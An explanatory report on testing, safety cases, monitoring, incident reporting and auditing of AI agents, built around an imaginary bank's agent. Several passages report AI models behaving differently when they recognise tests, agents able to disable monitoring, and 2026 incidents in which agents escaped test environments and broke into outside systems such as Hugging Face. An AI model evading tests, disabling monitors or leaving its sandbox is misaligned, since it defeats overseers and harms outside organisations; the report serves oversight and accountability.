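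The conclusion an auditor can draw from a small sample with no failures also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the auditor's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which places that burden on whoever wants to overturn it. If the bank runs 50 conversations and sees no failures, an auditor who presumes that the agent is sound has no reason to change her mind. But an auditor who presumes a failure rate of at least 1% until the bank shows otherwise should refuse to pass the agent, because 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. A presumption of soundness gives providers a reason to test as little as possible, and the opposite presumption seems wiser for an agent that can move money.

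### When the numbers mislead

The formula depends on four assumptions, any of which can be false: the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent, the failure rate stays the same, and the tester recognises every failure.

**Unrepresentative cases.** If 2% of the bank's customers write in Polish, 300 randomly chosen conversations will include about six in Polish. If all six pass, the bank can conclude only that the failure rate for these customers is below about 39%. To get a useful estimate, the bank would have to test Polish conversations separately and in much larger numbers.

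**Linked failures.** In the pilot, the firm Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant, for example by removing values or inserting errors. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but ten versions of one query may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If a bank builds 300 tests from 30 variations on each of ten conversations, they could provide as little evidence about the failure rate as ten independent trials. Ten independent trials without a failure would show only that the rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

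**Hostile users.** A low failure rate in ordinary conversations is almost no evidence of security, because thieves choose their words to get past the agent's instructions. If one attempt in 1,000 works, a thief who makes 1,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then reuse the wording that worked and sell it to others.

When the bank reruns its fixed set of tests after a model update, it should also add new ones, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. One certification scheme for agents requires fresh tests every quarter.

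Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Language models can also behave differently under test, without anyone having programmed them to. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or unusually easy opportunities to misbehave, and developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. A model that recognises a test might be more careful than it would be with a real customer. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this, because they only give a more precise measure of how the model behaves in tests.

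The bank can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real enquiries or by hiding test conversations among live ones. It can also compare the error rate in its tests with the rate in the 200 real conversations that staff read each week. A much higher rate in real use would be a warning that the model may behave differently when tested, although unrepresentative tests could also explain the gap. A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test, since its written reasoning can omit what influenced a decision. People recognise tests too, and specialists who learn what planted plans look like will catch those and miss others.

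**Automatic judges that miss failures.** Reading 30,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so most testers in the pilot had a language model judge at least some of the answers. If the judge catches only half of the failures, 300 trials in which it finds none put an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. AI Verify Foundation recommends in its report that human experts check the judge's marks. In a guest article in the report, a partner at the accountancy firm PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the system under test, though PwC had not observed this in its own work. The bank can estimate how many failures its judge misses by having experts mark a sample of conversations, which must include some that the judge passed.

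### Building a safety case

Whether the bank should let its agent change customers' contact details depends on test results, controls and assumptions about what thieves will try, so no single test can settle it. A safety case combines all three in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from railways to healthcare have since adopted them.

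A safety case starts with a claim that could be wrong. The bank might claim that, over the next six months, version 4 of the agent will not make it easier for a thief to take over an account than it is by phoning the call centre. It then divides the claim into smaller ones, as in this imaginary example:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change contact details until the customer passes a fresh identity check | The account software rejected all 300 attempts to skip the check, and a developer found no other route to the records | A later update could open another route |
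| The check stops impostors at least as well as the call centre does | Red-teamers with stolen personal details succeeded in 2 of 400 attempts in the app and 20 of 400 by phone | None of them used a device that had once belonged to the customer's household |
| The bank detects and reverses takeovers that succeed | Alerts go to the old phone number, and staff restored the account within an hour in two drills | Both drills took place during office hours |

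The bank still has to explain why the evidence supports its claims, including why its red-teamers were a fair substitute for real thieves. Feakins and colleagues found this reasoning missing from one published framework for AI safety cases, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

Writing down the doubts is probably the most useful part. The doubt about household devices applies to the woman whose former partner still has a tablet that receives her messages. Red-teamers who worked only with stolen details would have missed this case. The bank could now disconnect old devices before any change of details and test that measure, or it could prevent the agent from changing details until it has done both.

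AI developers began using safety cases recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models produce them and that governments encourage this, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It listed guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and investigating incidents in which models misbehave.

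OpenAI presented these guidelines as a work in progress. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", said it was still working on a framework, and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. These are isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Covering the earlier stages improves on looking only at the launch, because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Safeguards like these could supply evidence for a safety case, but a developer would still have to argue that together they make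 the model safe enough, and that argument remains a first-party assessment unless outsiders can examine it.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most AI safety cases justify a release by saying that tests found no serious faults. Engineers in older industries argue instead from the decisions they made throughout development. For example, an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers reduced the chance of harm at every step, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

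OpenAI's attention to training partly answers this criticism, which is sound but may underestimate a difference between the two fields. Nobody can yet predict how a change to a model's training will affect its behavior as confidently as an aircraft designer can usually predict how a thicker wing will behave. Good decisions during development strengthen an AI safety case, but for now it has to rely heavily on tests, with all the weaknesses described above.

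### When the conclusion comes first

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a team from the Ministry of Defence. The official review of 2009 called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

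Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, restated its findings to nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case had cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or serviced Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. It left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

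His explanation goes beyond one careless contractor. People who wrote military safety cases tended to set out to show that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. If everyone already knows the conclusion, the work becomes a search for supporting documents, and the finished safety case gives false reassurance. Auditors didn't correct this because they tended to check whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. The public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

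The danger is at least as great for AI. A developer with a launch date and a rival about to release a better model wants to conclude that its own system is safe to release. It can also use AI to write hundreds of pages of fluent argument for that conclusion in an afternoon.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, make them short and plain, and give a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind authors that they were managing danger and should not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. They also object to some AI researchers' suggestion that a developer's safety case be reviewed alongside a separate risk case, which they say misreads a proposal meant to replace safety cases altogether.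 Their historical point is fair, but a separate risk case could still help, because an author who has spent months defending a system is badly placed to attack it. The bank could reasonably ask its fraud team to write the strongest argument against giving the agent a new power.

British regulators have since turned many of these lessons into guidance. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that draws on Nimrod, and a framework for checking the cases themselves. The guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, contains several safeguards that would suit AI:

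- The people who will use the case help to prepare it, so that it reflects what happens on site.
- The authors identify weaknesses, optimism and uncertainty, and explain what they will do about outstanding problems.
- They state their key assumptions and how far the conclusion depends on each one.
- The case allows for independent review.
- The operator shows how it will control each hazard before the hazard exists, and updates the case when the plant changes.
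- The operator discloses any use of AI in drafting or analysis and checks that the results are fit for purpose.

Inspectors also check whether an operator added arguments after making its decisions. The bank's auditor could make a similar check by comparing dates. If the bank announced the launch in May and wrote its safety case in June, she has good reason to read the case sceptically.

These safeguards are sensible, but there is little proof that they work. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper, treats how far safety cases meet their intended needs as an open question and asks what research could answer it. A bank can't wait for that research, but it can make its own case easier to overturn by deciding before launch what would count against it. It might commit to withdrawing the agent's power to change contact details after a second successful takeover in any month, or as soon as the supplier changes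 the model without notice. This commitment is useful only if the bank finds out when either event happens.

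## Monitoring in use and incident reporting

The bank can respond to a second takeover in a month by withdrawing its agent's power to change contact details, but only if somebody notices the takeovers. Monitoring means measuring a system while people are using it. Before release, testers choose the inputs, usually know the right answers and can let the system fail without harming anyone. Once customers are choosing the inputs, staff have no marked answers to compare against, and a mistake may have cost someone money by the time they see it. Monitoring can therefore find problems that no tester thought of, but often only after they have happened.

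Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST and sorted monitoring into six categories. For the bank's agent, they might look like this:

| Category | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of answers that match the bank's current fees and rules |
| Operation | Response times, outages and failed connections to the payment software |
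| Human factors | How often customers repeat a question or ask for a person |
| Security | Attempts to talk the agent past its limits |
| Compliance | Repayment plans that reach customers without a specialist's approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers in debt do better or worse than they did with the call centre |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them.

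### What to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

When a customer asks a bank's AI agent about overdraft fees, the bank should log the time, the question, the documents the agent retrieved, its answer, and the versions of the model and instructions. If the answer is wrong, the retrieved documents show whether the agent misread the price list or received an old one.

An agent's log must also cover actions and permissions, because what the agent writes is poor evidence of what it did. The agent may tell a customer that it has refunded £30 when the payment software rejected the refund or paid £300. The bank should take this part of the record from the payment software. For each action, the record should include the account, the values before and after, the permission the agent used and the name of anyone who approved it. Staff can use the earlier values to reverse a change. The permission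 helps them find the cause. If the agent should never have held it, the bank must correct the agent's access settings. If the permission was proper but the agent used it badly, the bank must correct the agent or narrow its powers. The agent must not be able to edit or switch off the log. OpenAI's experience with agents that could disable monitoring supports this precaution.

One request may pass through the app, the rented model, the payment software and the fraud system, each with its own log. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The usual remedy is to give each request an identifier that every system records, so that an investigator can reconstruct the steps. This is harder across companies. Agents have no mature, standard form of identification yet, so if another firm's agent contacts the bank on a customer's behalf, the bank may be unable to tell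 whose agent it is.

How long to keep a log depends on how long it takes to discover mistakes. Someone may notice a wrong fee within days, but an unaffordable repayment plan could take nine months to fail. The bank might delete conversation texts after six months and keep the plans, approvals and version numbers for as long as customers can complain.

Privacy is a reason to keep less data in the logs. They will contain the new address of the woman who has left an abusive partner, and a bank employee may know him. Reviewers should see only the conversations assigned to them, with names and addresses masked, and the bank should record who opens each one. Masking does not fully protect privacy, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can still identify its user, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

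The bank can also rely on summaries of patterns across many conversations, such as those Anthropic's Clio produces. The bank could learn from a summary that complaints about refunds had doubled, but the summary would probably miss a single account takeover, and nobody could use it to reconstruct one. The bank therefore needs the full text for investigations, under tighter rules than the summaries. The law or a promise to customers may also prevent the bank from sharing that text with the model's supplier, the company best placed to correct the model.

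### Accuracy and drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or results over time. Suppose the share of conversations in Polish rises from 2% to 8%. Lenders often measure such shifts with the population stability index, which adds up the following for every category:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

For Polish, this comes to 0.06 × ln 4, or about 0.083. The other languages together add about 0.004, for a total of 0.087. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a negligible change. Yet Polish conversations have quadrupled from 200 to 800 a week, and the bank has hardly tested its agent in Polish. An index for all customers can hide a large change in a small group, so the bank should track the groups it worries about separately.

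Results can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and nobody updates the agent's documents, customers ask the same questions as before and get wrong answers.

The bank needs to know the right answers to measure accuracy, but Rao and colleagues report that these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Staff can look up a fee, but nobody knows for months whether a customer could afford a repayment plan. Until then, the bank has to use indirect signs such as complaints and the share of plans that specialists reject. Both can mislead, because unhappy customers are the most likely to give feedback and rejections also fall when specialists stop reading the plans.

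The bank should decide in advance how large a change will trigger an investigation. Its staff already read 200 random conversations a week. If 2% of conversations normally contain an error, they will find four in an average week. If the bank investigates whenever they find nine or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, this rule has a 41% chance of raising an alarm in any one week and a 79% chance within three weeks. Until the bank catches the change, about 400 customers a week get a wrong answer instead of 200. A threshold of seven would have a 69% chance of catching the change in the first week, but would cause a false alarm about every nine weeks.

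### Automatic flags and rare events

Reading 200 conversations a week won't reveal much about harm that occurs once in 10,000. To detect such rare harm, the bank needs an automatic monitor that checks every interaction and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. The monitor can be a simple rule, such as flagging two changes of phone number in a day, or a language model that looks for signs of fraud.

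Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 interactions are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged interactions (0.94%) are harmful. Harmless interactions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces far more flags than there are harmful interactions. The monitor is still useful, because a reviewer is 94 times as likely to find harm in a flagged interaction as in a random one.

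At six minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from a million conversations takes about 1,000 hours. Our bank needs almost two years to reach a million conversations, so it would spend about ten hours a week on reviews and find roughly one harmful conversation in those two years. A company that handles a million conversations a day would need nearly 170 people reviewing flags for six hours each, every day.

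**Thresholds.** Many monitors score each interaction, and the organisation decides what score raises a flag. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the share of harmless interactions flagged to 0.1% but catches only 80% of the harmful ones. The monitor then raises about 1,080 flags, of which 7.4% are real, and reviewers need 108 hours to check them. The bank saves about 900 hours of review but misses 15 more harmful interactions, so catching each of those would have taken about 60 hours. That time is well spent if a thief is emptying an account but not if the agent is being rude, so the bank should set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

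A second check may work better than a stricter threshold. Suppose a slower, more careful model rechecks the original 10,094 flags, keeping 95% of the real ones and clearing 90% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 1,090 flags, nearly the same number as with the stricter threshold, but 90 are real instead of 80. The benefit shrinks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

The error rate also limits what the bank can safely automate. If it froze the account behind every flagged interaction, it would act on 9,999 harmless interactions to stop 95 harmful ones. Asking the flagged customers for another identity check would be easier to justify. Even when a false flag leads to no action, the customer loses some privacy because a stranger reads their conversation.

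After a hundred false alarms, reviewers may dismiss a real one. The bank can test for this by planting known harmful cases among the flags, as it does with repayment plans. It can also run such cases through the monitor to check the 95% catch rate, which the flags alone can't show because they leave out the cases the monitor misses. Searching for those by hand would be impractical, since staff would have to read about 446,000 unflagged interactions for a 95% chance of finding even one of the five missed cases.

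These figures hold only if the monitor covers every interaction. In 2026 an outside review found gaps in a leading AI laboratory's monitoring coverage. If a tenth of the harmful interactions bypass the bank's monitor, its overall catch rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, even though it still catches 95% of the rest. Employees who use AI tools through personal accounts create a similar gap.

### Follow-up and the power to stop a system

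One workshop participant told NIST that the plan was unclear once monitoring had detected an anomaly. For each kind of flag, the bank should decide who responds, how quickly, and what that person may do without asking anyone.

The best response is often to limit the agent, for example by removing its ability to make refunds while letting it continue to answer questions. If the fault began with an update, staff can roll the agent back to the previous version, provided the bank still has the old model, instructions and documents. A rollback doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. To stop the agent completely, staff must close the chat window, cancel its queued tasks and revoke its access to other software. Otherwise, a refund it has already started may still go through.

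A fast response matters more for agents than for chatbots that only write text. Staff can sometimes correct a wrong answer before the customer relies on it, but an agent could change hundreds of accounts before a reviewer opens the first flag. The bank therefore needs some automatic limits, such as a rule that suspends all changes of contact details after 20 in ten minutes. It should monitor totals as well as single actions, because a thief who persuades the agent to refund £50 to each of 400 accounts takes £20,000 without exceeding the per-customer limit.

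The night-shift supervisor should be able to suspend the agent without permission, but restarting it should require its owner's approval. Suspending a healthy agent interrupts the bank's service for a few hours, but customers could lose their savings if a faulty one is restarted.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act sets rules on logging, monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as the CV-ranking tool. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require these systems to record events automatically, and require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These rules apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal discrimination that emerges only over several rounds of recruitment, so an employer has reason to keep some records longer.

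Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. The technical file must include a plan for this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the July amendments, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. If the Commission meets that date, vendors of hiring tools will have three months to use them.

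Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. According to the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, these are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
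- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice turns this into deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the deadlines and the Commission's template for these reports. Both sets of deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident:

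| Type of incident | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these periods are outer limits for high-risk systems. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains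 that some providers will report to the AI Office instead, mainly those whose system runs on their own general-purpose model.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers one less reason not to report incidents.

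A company that doesn't monitor its AI system may never become aware of an incident. The CV tool could unlawfully reject qualified women for a year without any single rejection looking wrong. Someone would have to compare thousands of applications to see the pattern, and the reporting deadline would not start until then. The reporting duty therefore depends heavily on the monitoring duty in Article 72.

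Providers also lack settled guidance on what to report. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives early detection of risks as one of the draft's aims. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* includes misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among its examples of malfunctions. A malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The final guidance was due in August 2025, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

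Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not explicitly postpone them. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A vendor of hiring tools probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested the reporting duty for general-purpose models. In each, AI models reached systems outside the environment where a company was testing or using them.

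| Company | What happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | Outside researchers published an account in September |
| OpenAI | In July, agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| Anthropic | Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed access to three organisations in late July, and had reported four cases by the end of September |
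| Meta | A model reached the internet during a security test and exploited a flaw in another company's service | Meta disclosed it in early August |

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an independent firm it had hired. Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating. That August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but described the agents' activity as "sustained". A fast response is a good sign, but it doesn't show how long the agents had been active before discovery. An organisation should measure both the time before an incident is discovered and the time from discovery to containment.

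OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in at Hugging Face. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report about RubyGems. It also didn't report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Researchers say the agents at RubyGems looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says they carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

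There is also disagreement about whether the AI Act covers such tests at all. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree, and that some believe a research exemption puts the tests outside the law.

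Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and its questions concern security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

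The RubyGems case shows the weakness of a reporting duty that depends on the severity of the harm. The developer has the logs and decides both how serious the incident was and whether to report it. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. Regulators would receive more trivial reports, but they could judge the severity themselves, and a developer could not use a lack of proof of harm as a reason not to report. The same question of where to set the threshold applies to the reporting duty in California's SB 53.

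### Incident databases

Several public databases record AI incidents, relying on news coverage or voluntary reports, and Rao and colleagues name three. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases from news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, which editors review. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

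Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Secure Privacy, a software vendor that summarises the index, calls this 55% increase a "leading indicator" and links it to weak governance. But the count is poor evidence that risk has risen.

The database doesn't record how much people used AI, so its totals don't measure the risk per use. If use doubled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth. The total also gives equal weight to a death and an embarrassing chatbot reply, and one entry can cover a single victim or thousands.

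The count also depends on what people notice and publish. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage". A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably make the news, while a hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified women may not. Publicity can also lead to more disclosures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. Such incidents may have become more common, or the first disclosure may have prompted the other companies to search their logs or speak up.

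The bank can estimate the rate of harmful conversations with its own agent because it knows how many conversations took place and roughly what share of the harmful ones its monitor catches. The public databases are more useful as a source of examples. The bank's fraud team could search them for cases in which criminals manipulated a customer-service agent, then try the same methods on the bank's agent and check whether the monitor flags them.

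## Independent audits

OpenAI decided for itself that the RubyGems incident did not need a formal report. Companies also produce most of the other evidence about their AI systems, including model cards, test results, monitoring logs and safety cases. Independent auditors can look in places the company overlooked, and they should have less to lose by reporting what they find, though how much less depends on who chose and pays them.

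### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the bank reports that lending specialists reviewed all 7,800 repayment plans its agent drafted between January and June. The board hires an audit firm for an outside opinion.

The bank and the auditor first negotiate the scope of the audit. The bank will let her examine only repayment plans. She also wants to examine changes of contact details, but the bank refuses because it is rebuilding that feature. She can accept the narrower scope if her report states what the audit leaves out and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more.

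They then agree on the criterion that a specialist must assess every plan the agent drafts before the customer receives it. The auditor records her planned tests before she sees any data.

The contract lists what the auditor may see, including the approval queue, the loan system, access logs and staff. She reads customers' files on a bank laptop in the bank's offices, so no copies leave the building. If the bank withheld August's logs in a later audit without a good reason, she should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as the rules for financial auditors already provide.

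During the fieldwork, the auditor finds that the bank counted plans from the specialists' queue, where all 7,800 have an approval. She starts instead from the loan system, which lists 8,034 new plans, and finds that the other 234 never entered the queue. The bank's report was accurate about every plan it counted, and its author may have been honest.

The bank then reads a draft and replies. It shows that call-centre staff wrote 90 of the 234 plans themselves, so the rule did not apply to those plans, and the auditor lowers her figure to 144. The bank also asks her to change "did not meet the criterion" to "largely met the criterion". She refuses because her wording is a judgement, not a factual error, and includes the bank's objection in the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend scheduled opportunities for such replies, a record of how the auditor dealt with them, and arbitration for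 disputes that remain.

The final report gives the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusion and reasoning. It concludes that 144 of the agent's 7,944 plans (1.8%) reached customers without review. The board receives the full text, and the public version omits details that would help a thief.

During the follow-up, the bank finds that its software had sent plans for small debts straight to customers. It stops this and has specialists review the 144 plans. Three months later, the auditor compares the two lists again so that the board doesn't have to rely on managers' promise to fix the problem.

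### Auditing the organisation and auditing the system

This audit examined a process. An audit of behaviour would test the agent itself, for example by asking it several hundred customer questions and marking the answers. Either kind of audit can be misleading on its own.

If a bank never tested its agent in Polish, a process audit might find every test, approval and review on record even though the agent misquotes fees in Polish.

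Cen and Alur want auditors to be able, at a minimum, to query a system. Whatever an auditor observes this way certainly came from that system, and she can use the same test on different models without seeing anyone's trade secrets. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that auditors cannot learn the developer's intentions from such tests or establish whether it follows good practice. A bank's system might give good answers in a behaviour audit, for example, because the bank was lucky with that version, even if it has no procedure for checking the next.

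Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part an auditor examined and wrong about the whole. They describe four ways to make one when auditing an AI developer:

- The auditor tests the well-behaved public model, while the company's staff use a less restricted one internally.
- The model she tests is the right one, but customers use it with different filters, tools or instructions.
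- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and complete it in harmless-looking pieces across several.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want the lead auditor to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned.

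### The case for using outsiders

The argument for independent audits is that insiders have reasons to report good news, the facts needed to check their reports are confidential, outsiders with access can judge those facts, and readers can trust those outsiders. The last two claims are currently much weaker than the first two.

There is good evidence that insiders' incentives matter. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Close-knit teams can also talk themselves out of doubts without meaning to deceive anyone. Before some recent model releases, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Insiders do sometimes report bad news, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, but a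 customer can't tell from a favourable report whether the company was candid.

Confidentiality is often justified too. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help an attacker, and the bank's logs contain customers' addresses. But companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing information, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that legitimate reasons explain all the gaps in what developers publish. An auditor can check whether information is being withheld for good reason without revealing it. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a developer's unredacted risk document and could then state publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

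Outsiders need skill and access to evaluate AI systems, and both were scarce when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. They estimated that specialised safety evaluation organisations for frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time in total. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body with its own priorities.

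Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those who received a model before release usually had it for a few weeks at most, and sometimes only for days. Some found that a company had changed the model halfway through their tests, which invalidated the earlier results. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internals. Secure rooms and monitored laptops could allow deeper access without leaks, and company lawyers already use similar arrangements in mergers. One software system for tests that protect both the company and the evaluator has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

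The hardest part of an independent audit is making it trustworthy, because the audited company usually chooses the auditor and often pays her. A contract can forbid tying her fee to her findings, but she still knows that the company will decide whether to hire her again. A frontier AI company may also decide whether she gets access to its next model. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work there before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

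Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so auditors might have to find other customers or accept a looser limit.

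### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

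Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly placed 233 under new ones for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
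- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

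Under the old rules, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. That was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Many reports showed pollution just under the legal limit. When the colleges checked, they found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could now identify them.

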